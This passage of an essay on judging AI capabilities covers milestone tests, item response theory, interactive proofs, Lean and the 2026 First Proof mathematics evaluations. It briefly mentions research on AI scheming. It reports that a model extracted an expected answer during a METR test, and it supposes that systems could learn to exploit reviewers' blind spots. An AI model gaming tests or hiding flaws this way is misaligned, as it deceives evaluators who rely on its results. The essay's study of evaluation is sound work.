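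Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system can break into a company's database. She knows one way to do it: send an employee a convincing email, steal his password and log in. She makes these steps the milestones. The system writes poor emails and fails all ten runs at the first milestone. But it might be able to get in without a password by exploiting a flaw in the database software. She could run the first milestone another thousand times without learning this, because she has never given the system a reason to look for the flaw.

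A capable system might also skip steps that its evaluators look for. Højmark and colleagues found that models could sometimes give the correct output of a long program without running it. If running the program is a milestone, a grader who looks for evidence of the run will record a failure, even though the model already has the output it needs for the next step.

In a milestone test, a run ends when the system gets the milestone wrong, but in a real task the system might notice the mistake an hour later and go back. The better a system is at recovering, the more a milestone test will underrate it. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes keeping training examples in which an agent makes a mistake and then recovers, evidently so that agents learn to do this.

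The system may also improve as it works. The calculation with 8.8% allows the system a memory, but only if that memory never raises its chance of success above the limit. An agent that keeps notes on its failed attempts may learn from them, as a person learns about a lock by failing to pick it 20 times. Barnett and Thiergart's warning that a model might learn the missing skills during the task also applies here, since a system that fails every milestone at first could still finish.

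### Who draws up the list?

Dividing a task into parts that can be tested may take as much expertise as doing the task. If Chi's undergraduates had divided a physics problem into steps, they would probably have organised the steps around the pulleys and springs, and might have left out the one step that mattered.

Engineers who design automated vehicles do something similar with a capability graph. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes how experts identify the capabilities a vehicle needs for a driving manoeuvre, then the further capabilities those depend on. Arrows connect each capability to the ones it relies on and never form a loop. To find everything a vehicle needs, the experts have to consider many situations it could meet within the conditions it is designed for. They presumably know how to drive,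 so they have a good idea of what to include.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the idea to whether an AI system could secretly pursue goals its developers didn't intend. A developer could draw a graph of the capabilities this would require, then try to show that the system lacks some of them. The graph has to include every path to the harm, because a system that fails on the known paths could still succeed on one that nobody drew. Balesni and colleagues say that many of the assumptions their arguments need have not yet been confidently satisfied.

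Even a graph with every capability on it can leave out what happens when capabilities combine. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) analyses graphs in which an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. Such a graph can't represent two capabilities that produce a third only when combined. For example, a system that only knows chemistry or can only order goods online might be fairly harmless, but a system that can do both could obtain the ingredients for something dangerous. An evaluator can draw a more complicated graph that includes combinations, but has to think of them first.

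### Extrapolating from easier tasks

An evaluator who can't divide a hard task into parts might still find easier tasks of the same kind. If the system solves 90% of the easy problems, 60% of the moderate ones and 30% of the hard ones, she could try to extend the trend to problems she can't solve.

Designers of exams have a theory for this, called item response theory. It places people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale, so that a person's chance of answering correctly depends on the distance between the two. A common version is

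P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The last parameter, c, is the chance of guessing correctly, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* sets at 1/k for a multiple-choice question with k options and at zero for an open-ended one. If a = 1 and c = 0, a system has a 50% chance on a question that matches its ability and about a 5% chance on one that is three units harder.

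Once the evaluator has estimated a system's ability, she can predict how it will do on any question whose difficulty she knows. But she normally estimates difficulty from how many test-takers answer correctly. If everyone has failed a question, a difficulty of 10 fits the results about as well as a difficulty of 100. And if nobody knows the answer, she can't tell who has failed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) ran into the first of these problems when it jointly estimated the abilities of many models and the difficulties of many benchmarks. It estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models, but the models' scores on them were mostly on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the score. The paper therefore describes these difficulty estimates as very uncertain and probably too high. One of the harder benchmarks it covered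 was Tier 4 of FrontierMath. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier in September 2026. This doesn't show that the earlier estimate was wrong, because newer models are more capable, but a prediction based on it about what AI couldn't do would have been useful for less than a year.

A system that answers everything correctly presents the reverse problem, because any sufficiently high ability fits its results. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* therefore measures ability using only questions that at least one of the three strongest reference models got wrong. This works as long as such questions exist and have reliable answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that experts may disagree about the right answers to the hardest questions, and that several experts may have to deliberate before they can defend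 one. The answer key is therefore often least reliable for the hardest questions, which are the ones the evaluator has to extrapolate from.

The simple formula also assumes that all the questions depend on one ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item response theory for AI tests but says that this assumption never quite holds. Checking a proof, for example, may take a different ability from writing one. This matters less when the evaluator compares systems on questions similar to those she has already used than when she extrapolates to harder ones, because easy mathematics problems might mostly require careful calculation while the hardest require a new idea.

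Systems can also change their method as a task gets harder, so a trend measured on easier versions may not continue. Suppose a model adds numbers without writing code and makes more mistakes with every extra digit. An evaluator who tests it on numbers of up to eight digits might predict that it will almost always fail on 50-digit numbers. But if the model switches to writing a short program for long sums, it will get nearly all of them right.

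If a computer generates questions by a rule that also fixes the answers, an evaluator can make the questions harder without finding a better expert. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) does this with sequences and measures ability in bits of information rather than against a particular group of test-takers. The paper suggests moving on to small simulated worlds, where the solution would be a way of acting. The evaluator would still have to explain why a system that is good at sequences should also be good at choosing treatments for patients.

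### Inferring several abilities at once

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, raise another objection to item response theory, that it measures ability and difficulty relative to the group tested. A system's estimated ability can therefore change when the evaluator adds other systems or new questions. This is awkward in AI, where new systems appear every few months.

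Their alternative infers a single system's abilities from what each task demands and how well the system does on it. Suppose an agent fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It may not know that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be bad at getting around walls. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely. The evaluator writes down how she thinks demands and abilities combine to produce success, and a computer finds the abilities that best explain all the results. For example, she can multiply two abilities when a task requires both and neither can make up for the other.

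Burden and colleagues used this method on 68 agents from a competition in a simulated 3D environment. It predicted success on new tasks more accurately than the agents' average scores did, at least for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. This is useful evidence that an evaluator can use results on one set of tasks to predict performance on another. But the new tasks came from the same competition and were no harder than the earlier ones.

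The scale also stopped at the hardest task. Navigation ability could range from 0 to 5.3 because 5.3 was the greatest distance to a reward in the tests. The best agent succeeded 99% of the time and received the maximum score, so the method could not show how much farther it could have navigated, if at all.

In a second experiment, one team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and another team tried to work them out from the agents' results. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did much better with agents whose behaviour depended only on features it had included in its model. Its estimates of how well an agent understood that hidden objects still exist, on a scale from 0 to 1, were typically off by 0.13 for those agents and by 0.28 for all 30.

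The second team's method couldn't identify the "fraudsters", agents that imitated this knowledge with a trick, such as going to the last place they had seen the reward. Another agent was good at finding hidden objects only when they were under cups, and the method wrongly concluded that it lacked the ability altogether. The researchers missed these possibilities even though they knew the test well. Burden and colleagues say the biggest difficulty in building such a model is that evaluators need detailed knowledge of the field. An evaluator who doesn't understand how a system solves problems will often leave out the feature that best explains its results.

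### Google's quantum computer

Physicists have had to extrapolate in this way too. In 2019, Google ran random circuits (sequences of operations) on a quantum processor called Sycamore and claimed that the best classical computer would need 10,000 years to do the same. The processor produced a long list of strings of ones and zeros. A perfect machine would produce some strings more often than others, and *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits* (2021) explains that measuring the real processor's accuracy requires calculating exactly how likely a perfect machine was to produce each string on the list. Google had said this calculation was out of reach for the hardest circuits, so it estimated the accuracy on those circuits from simplified versions that an ordinary computer could simulate.

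This method is reasonable if the processor makes the same kinds of error on both versions, and more convincing if the two versions agree wherever someone can check both. Later simulations made it possible to check the hard circuits more directly. *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* (2022) reports a method that calculates exact values for Sycamore's circuits, so researchers who use it don't have to rely on the simplified ones. It takes about 2.5 times as long per value as the processor.

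Google's figure of 10,000 years was a different sort of claim, an upper bound on what classical computers could do, and it held up badly. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of these simulations, one group found an algorithm that it estimated would be about 10,000 times faster, reducing the time to roughly a year. Another group simulated a shallower version of the experiment in 264 seconds, about twice as fast as Sycamore. Hardware had also improved, but much of the gain came from better ways to organise the calculation. Google had estimated how long known methods would take, which couldn't establish how long an undiscovered method would take.

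Google's engineers also had a large advantage over most evaluators of AI. They had chosen every operation in the circuits, so they knew exactly what they left out when they simplified them. Someone who makes an easier version of an open mathematical problem usually doesn't know what made the original hard, so she may remove it without realizing it.

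## When can an evaluator check an answer it could not have found?

Google had to estimate Sycamore's accuracy on the hardest circuits because it thought a direct check was out of reach. Many answers are far easier to check. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to fill in. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of differential equations. Courses teach solution techniques without justifying them, but a student can still check a solution by substituting it into the equation.

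In computer science, a yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP for grids of any size, and the finished grid is the certificate. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP aren't in P, which would make finding some answers much harder than checking them, but nobody has proved this.

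A problem belongs to NP only if a proposed solution is easy to check, so the existence of NP doesn't show that checking is usually easier than finding. The definition also doesn't require a "no" answer to be easy to check. If a system says a large sudoku has no solution, it can't provide a finished grid as proof, and there may be no short way to confirm that it is right.

### Problems built backwards

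An evaluator can start from an answer and use it to build a problem that she couldn't otherwise solve. For example, she can use a laptop to quickly find two 300-digit primes, multiply them and ask the system for the factors. Nobody has published a practical way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer, and much of the internet's security depends on how hard this is.

An evaluator can build a problem from a known answer, for example by multiplying two primes and asking the system to factor the product. The problem is then certain to have a solution, so a failure can't be due to a broken question, as some failures on FrontierMath may have been. She can delete the primes afterward, because she can check the system's answer by multiplication. Deleting them leaves no answer key for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol to find, as it did when it extracted an expected answer during one of METR's tests.

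The same method works for some other skills. To test integration, she can write down a complicated function, differentiate it and ask the system to recover the original. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from cryptography, where some applications need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard. It is much easier to choose the factors first, multiply them and add 1, repeating with new factors until the result is prime.

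Planted problems may differ from natural ones, though. Differentiating a function usually makes it longer, so integration problems built this way tend to have long questions and short answers. A system that does well on them may do badly on problems with short questions and long answers. And if the evaluator plants security flaws in a program, she can plant only the kinds she already knows.

### Freivalds' test

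The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a long calculation without repeating it. Suppose a system multiplies two matrices, A and B, each an n × n grid of numbers, and claims that the product is C. The usual method takes n³ multiplications. To check the claim, the evaluator flips coins to fill a column r with n zeros and ones, then checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, and the check does this three times, so it takes about 3n². When n is 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

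If C is right, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, let D = AB − C, which must have a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. The two results agree in row i only if

D_i1·r_1 + D_i2·r_2 + … + D_in·r_n = 0.

With every other coin flip fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D_ij, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two values of r_j can make the sum zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

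For example, suppose A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], with a semicolon between the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the system gives 51 as the last entry. If r is (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the evaluator misses the error. If r is (0, 1), one side is (22, 50) and the other is (22, 51), so she catches it. She would also catch it with (1, 1) but not with (0, 0), so the check works for half of the four possible choices of r.

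To draw a conclusion from ten failed runs, an evaluator has to assume that the system behaves similarly on every run. Freivalds' test doesn't require this assumption, because all the randomness comes from her own coin flips. The one-in-a-million limit holds for any wrong answer, even one designed to fool her. But she must flip the coins after the system has given its final C, because a system with access to r beforehand could easily construct a wrong matrix that passes.

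### Confirming that two graphs are different

With coin flips, an evaluator can also confirm some answers that have no obvious certificate. A graph, in this sense, is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A system that says two graphs are the same can supply the relabelling, and the evaluator can check it line by line. A system that says they are different has no relabelling to show, and she can't try them all, since even 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. She can, however, play a guessing game:

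1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the result to the system.
3. The system says which of the two graphs she started from.

If the graphs are different, the scrambled graph matches only one of them, and a capable enough system can always tell which. If they are the same up to relabelling, the scrambled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so no system, however capable, can do better than guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

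After 20 correct answers, the evaluator can be almost certain that the graphs differ, though she couldn't have worked this out herself and still doesn't know what the difference is. Wrong answers are less informative, because the graphs may be the same or the system may not be good enough to tell them apart. Existing programs can distinguish most pairs of graphs, so few evaluators would need this game. It matters more because it shows that someone can confirm an answer without being able to follow the reasoning behind it.

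### Interactive proofs

The guessing game is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) defines it as an exchange in which a verifier limited to polynomial time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier must almost always accept a true claim from an honest prover and almost always reject a false claim, whatever the prover does.

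Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These questions include whether the first player can force a win in many board games. A verifier can check more with two provers. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that she can check computations that take exponentially long by testing the provers' answers against each other, much as police might question two suspects.

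These results apply only to questions with an exact mathematical form, and the prover may have to do a huge amount of computation. Nobody knows how to put a question like "is this the right treatment for this patient?" into such a form.

An auditor can, however, use the same approach to check a developer's claim about a test score. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that with the developer's help, an auditor can detect an error of size g by grading about 1/g answers. Working alone, she would have to grade roughly 1/g².

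Suppose a developer claims that its system scores 90%, and an auditor wants to know if the true score is 88% or lower. She draws 10,000 fresh questions, and the developer sends her its grade for every answer. If the true score is 88%, the developer will almost certainly have to falsify more than one grade in 100 to reach 90%. If she regrades 300 answers chosen at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those false grades. Regrading 300 answers instead of all 10,000 would save a great deal of money if each answer takes a specialist a day to judge.

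The auditor still needs someone who can grade those 300 answers, and the two sides have to grade in nearly the same way. Couteau and colleagues designed a protocol for graders who disagree, but it can detect only errors larger than twice the average disagreement. If the graders honestly disagree about 1% of the answers, the auditor can't use the protocol to check a score to within two points. If they disagree about one answer in ten, as experts do in some kinds of work, she can detect only an exaggeration of more than 20 points.

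### Programs and models that prove their answers

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) applied interactive proofs to ordinary software. A program checker tests a program's answer for one input, and it may run the program on other inputs to do so. In Mori and Itoh's informal definition, the checker must almost always accept a correct program and almost always reject a program whose answer for that input is wrong. It doesn't have to find faults that affect only other inputs.

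Suppose someone claims that a program can tell whether two graphs are isomorphic. If the program answers "no", the checker plays the guessing game. If it answers "yes", the checker uses it to build the relabelling one point at a time, marking a point in each graph and asking whether the marked graphs still match. The checker continues until it either has a relabelling that anyone can check or finds that the program's answers contradict each other.

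Amit and colleagues trained language models to supply proofs of this sort. They imagine a student who asks a model an algebra question he can't solve, and the model answers 42. He knows the model scores 90% on average on algebra tests, but he wants to know whether *this* answer is right. A self-proving model would also give him a proof that a simple program written by people could check.

In one experiment, a very small model found the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6. Since 6 itself divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. The checker confirms the equation and that the answer divides both numbers, so it rejects every wrong answer, whatever proof comes with it.

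| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

An evaluator who counted only the proven answers would have a very secure lower bound on each model's accuracy. But she would mistake more than a third of the second-row model's correct answers for failures, so her count would be a poor upper bound. The task was also easy, because Euclid's method finds greatest common divisors quickly. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write proofs for a checker, but not that it can prove answers nobody else could find.

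### What a Lean proof guarantees

Proof assistants such as Lean are the most general checkers for mathematics. Formalisation means translating a theorem and its proof into a language that a computer can check. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step of the proof. *Trusting the Verifier* argues that a weak checker deserves more trust than a powerful one, because it handles only small steps. The software or AI system that finds the proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, provided the kernel works.

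If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions that the proof uses. The evaluator can rely on this even if she can't follow a single line of the proof. However, Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what she wanted to ask.

Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, states that for *every* whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If a translator putting the theorem into Lean mistakenly wrote "for *some* n above 2", the statement would be far easier to prove, because Fermat himself proved the case n = 4. Lean would accept a proof of the easier statement, and the evaluator might think the system had proved the original theorem.

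The definitions can also be wrong. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero usually gives 0 as well. Experienced users know these conventions, but a formula copied from a textbook may mean something slightly different in Lean. New definitions are riskier. If somebody defines a kind of shape so strictly that no such shape exists, any claim about all such shapes is trivially true, so proving it is worthless.

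A formal theorem may also contain an assumption that wasn't in the original problem, such as that a certain function is smooth. If two of its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Lean can help reveal some added assumptions by listing every axiom that a proof depends on, including Lean's placeholder for an unproved step if the author used it. But only somebody who understands the original problem can tell whether an assumption stated in the theorem belongs there.

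Formalisation saves experts a lot of work, since reading a statement and its definitions usually takes much less time than reading the proof. The evaluator still needs experts, though, and would be wise to have them write the formal statement before the system starts. A system that writes both the statement and the proof can end up with a statement it can prove instead of the one she cares about. This is a practical concern, because many of the AI-written proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean versions.

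### Does AI master the easily checked tasks first?

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result correlates closely with the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

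Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise success. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and tests them. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size, because a computer can immediately measure how good each attempt is.

METR's 2026 results fit the claim fairly well, since models improved rapidly on software tasks with clear criteria but still failed at tasks that call for judgment. Wei's own evidence is weaker. He points out that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular, so there are few scores for AI on hard-to-verify tasks.

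The law is also hard to refute, because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. The factors of a 600-digit number are very easy to verify, but if AI never learns to find them, a defender of the law could always say that the task wasn't possible. Wei's condition about ranking better explains such a failure. A guess that is one digit away from the right factor is no more useful than any other wrong guess, so a system can't learn by getting gradually closer.

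Evaluators can make some tasks easier to verify by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are answer keys for mathematics competitions and thorough tests for code. *rethinking verifiability* separates problems like these, which can be checked only with privileged information such as a key, from problems that contain everything needed to check an answer. A problem that no human has solved has no answer key, so an evaluator can use it only if it is of the second kind.

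If Wei is even roughly right, the evaluator also has a sampling problem. AI is likely to be strongest on the tasks where she can check superhuman answers, so she should be wary of assuming that the system does equally well on tasks she can't check.

### When checking is as hard as finding

Wei acknowledges that some answers take as long to check as to find, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

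One of his examples of easy verification, that a layperson can quickly check whether a website works properly, is more doubtful. She can see whether the pages load, but not whether a security flaw lets strangers read her private messages.

A single input that breaks a program is enough to show that it has a security flaw, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years. Claims that a plan has no harmful side effects, or that a long argument has no false step, have the same form. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists coding among the tasks that are easy to verify, but says that for larger systems, even many automatically generated tests can verify the code only "to an extent".

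The evaluator may also not know what to look for. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which is less optimistic about verification than the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates this with household goods such as a keyboard, a chair and a refrigerator. It predicts that thorough research into any of them would usually reveal defects worth paying to avoid, which manufacturers had little reason to fix because buyers don't notice them. This is a guess about consumer goods, but an AI system trained on human approval might similarly learn to neglect qualities that evaluators don't notice.

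Optimists can reply that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. If one AI system claims that another's code is insecure, it can prove this by breaking in. This is a strong argument for having AI systems look for each other's mistakes, including in debates. But if the system checking the code finds nothing, the code may be secure or may contain a flaw that is too well hidden for the system to find.

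An evaluator doesn't have to accept every answer she gets. Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But anyone can write a program that obviously stops, and an evaluator who asked for one could reject any program that left her in doubt. This works well if she wants a lower bound on what the system can do and can wait for an answer she can check. It works less well if she can't follow any of the good answers, as with an unusual medical treatment that no doctor would choose.

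### What makes an answer checkable

Freivalds' test works because even one wrong entry makes at least half of all possible tests fail, however large the matrix. A flaw in a computer program, by contrast, may affect only one input in 10³⁸, and random tests will almost certainly miss it. Computer scientists have found ways to rewrite any formal proof so that any mistake makes many of the possible checks fail. A verifier can then read a few randomly chosen bits and probably notice if the proof is false. Mistakes don't spread this way in ordinary arguments, and a single false line can invalidate a 200-page proof even if every other line is correct.

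Repeating a check helps only if the mistakes are independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory of interactive proofs treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas a person reviewing an AI's answer may make mistakes. If she misses a false step because she is tired, she may well catch it the next day, but rereading won't help if she missed it because she doesn't know a relevant theorem.

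The number of attempts the system gets also matters. If a reviewer accepts only 1% of wrong arguments but reviews 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that she will accept at least one, assuming her mistakes are independent. A system that has learned which mistakes she overlooks would have a much better chance of getting one accepted.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid these problems by asking for code with a formal proof that it has a particular property, instead of asking for secure code and testing it. A computer can check the proof, which covers every possible input, but she has to state the property exactly. A valid proof that a login program never accepts a wrong password wouldn't rule out that the program takes slightly longer to reject a nearly correct one. An attacker could use that difference to work out the password letter by letter.

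## What happened when mathematicians judged AI proofs of new results?

Mathematicians still write most proofs in prose, which Lean can't check, so people have to read them. In 2026, mathematicians had to read many proofs by AI systems. At first they could compare each one with a human proof, but by autumn they were judging proofs of claims that no human had proved.

### The answer that OpenAI took back

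In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, which poses ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages or less, but had never put the proofs online, so no AI system could have seen them in training. They released the proofs on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

They had first tried some of the best public models. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that these models confidently wrote proofs for all ten problems, but experts who read the proofs found only two correct.

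OpenAI then tried an unreleased model. After hearing from experts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six of the model's proofs had a high chance of being correct, including the one for problem 2. A week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five. After reading First Proof's official commentary and other people's analysis, the company believed that the proof for problem 2 was wrong.

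OpenAI misjudged at least one proof in six, even though it had its own mathematicians, advice from outside experts and a public reputation to protect. It learned of the mistake within days, when mathematicians who knew a correct proof commented on the problem. On an open problem, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

It is also hard to tell how much of the work the model did alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner.

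### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

First Proof ran the systems itself for the second batch in June. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten new problems and 24 hours to solve them without human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times and have them check the work. They came from UCLA, Princeton and a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, whose harness is called ProofCouncil. Technical errors kept ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

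Thirty mathematicians from the relevant fields graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees judged each solution, and each could grade it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass. If a referee found an error and couldn't choose between minor and major revisions, First Proof told them to consider whether they would trust a competent colleague to fix it without anyone checking the correction. A correct proof couldn't fail for bad writing or missing citations alone.

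Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness on five each, and the Princeton harness on one. (The Princeton team reported that software faults had corrupted some of its runs.)

The referees mostly agreed with each other. The hardest case was ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, which relied on a supposedly known fact and cited two papers for it. One paper proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time working out how to prove it. They disagreed about whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it.

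None of the disagreements the editors describe was about whether a solution should pass. This is encouraging, but the referees met in person and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

### What a non-expert would have missed

A reader from outside the field would have had trouble judging the proofs, because they were often most detailed where detail mattered least. Abouzaid and colleagues say the referees kept finding routine steps worked out meticulously, while the hardest step was justified only by a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that doesn't contain the result.

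ChatGPT's answer to problem 4, for example, attributes a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who set the problem. The theorem is essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove, and it isn't in Guth's paper. An evaluator could discover that it is missing by looking for it in the paper, without understanding any of the geometry.

She would have been much less likely to find the error in ChatGPT's answer to problem 5, which is presented as a complete proof. The answer cites a real theorem but assumes that a property holds everywhere when the theorem guarantees it only *almost* everywhere, and this hides the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. To catch it, she would have to know exactly what the theorem guarantees and why the exceptions matter here.

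### Correct answers that didn't match

Human proofs helped the referees less than one might expect, because correct solutions could look quite different from them. On problem 5, ProofCouncil's proof took a different route from the human one and included a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. Problem 9 asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, and three systems gave correct answers that differed from the human one and from each other.

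Problem 3, which had no complete answer, asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set it had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect it may hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed their main idea but proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. Neither result includes the other. Three referees read ProofCouncil's proof and passed it, though a grader who only compared its answer with the human one would probably have failed it.

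Some developers grade by comparing answers because it takes much less work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a second language model graded its system's results on a later batch by comparing them with the published answers. The paper states that this grading compares statements and doesn't review the proofs.

### Human effort was a poor guide

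Before the test, First Proof asked the problem setters how hard their problems were. The table gives six of their estimates, ordered by time.

| Problem | Time the authors took, or expected someone to need | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
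| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months for two people | 2 of 3 |

Two mathematicians made a serious effort over several months to prove the result in problem 6, and two systems proved it within a day. No system solved problem 10, which a good student could supposedly finish in a few weeks. Ten problems are too few to establish a pattern, but an evaluator who judged difficulty by human effort would have underestimated the systems on problem 6 and overestimated them on problem 10. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggests instead that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the existing literature (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

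The headline of that *Nature* article is a little unfair to the systems. Humans were certain to score ten out of ten because First Proof used only problems that somebody had already solved. It had also checked that several leading models couldn't solve them in 30 minutes. On the other hand, it used only problems with human proofs of at most eight pages, and many proofs in mathematics are longer.

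The result also wasn't an upper bound on what AI could do in June, because First Proof accepted only publicly available models. This excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos. A month earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

### The third batch

First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October that the best system, ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, had solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for a total cost of $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system, if we ignore faults in citation and exposition.

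First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists three other systems. MerLean, which also used Astra, solved four problems. Siege, a harness from Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

ProofCouncil's two scores alone don't prove that it improved. First Proof says that it answered two more problems correctly than in June, which seems to credit it with the problem it lost to technical errors, since only six of its answers passed then. With ten problems per batch, luck matters a lot. If we treat the problems as a random sample, a score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and 9 out of 10 with one from about 56% to almost 100%. These ranges overlap a good deal. I'd still be surprised if the system hadn't improved, given how much better its base model had become on other tests.

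The third batch was the first in which wrong answers lost points, so that systems would have a reason to leave a problem blank. Siege declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. An evaluator who can't check proofs could trust a system's answers if it declined the problems it would otherwise get wrong. Ten problems are weak evidence, but these results give her no reason to trust a system more because it sometimes declines.

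### New to whom?

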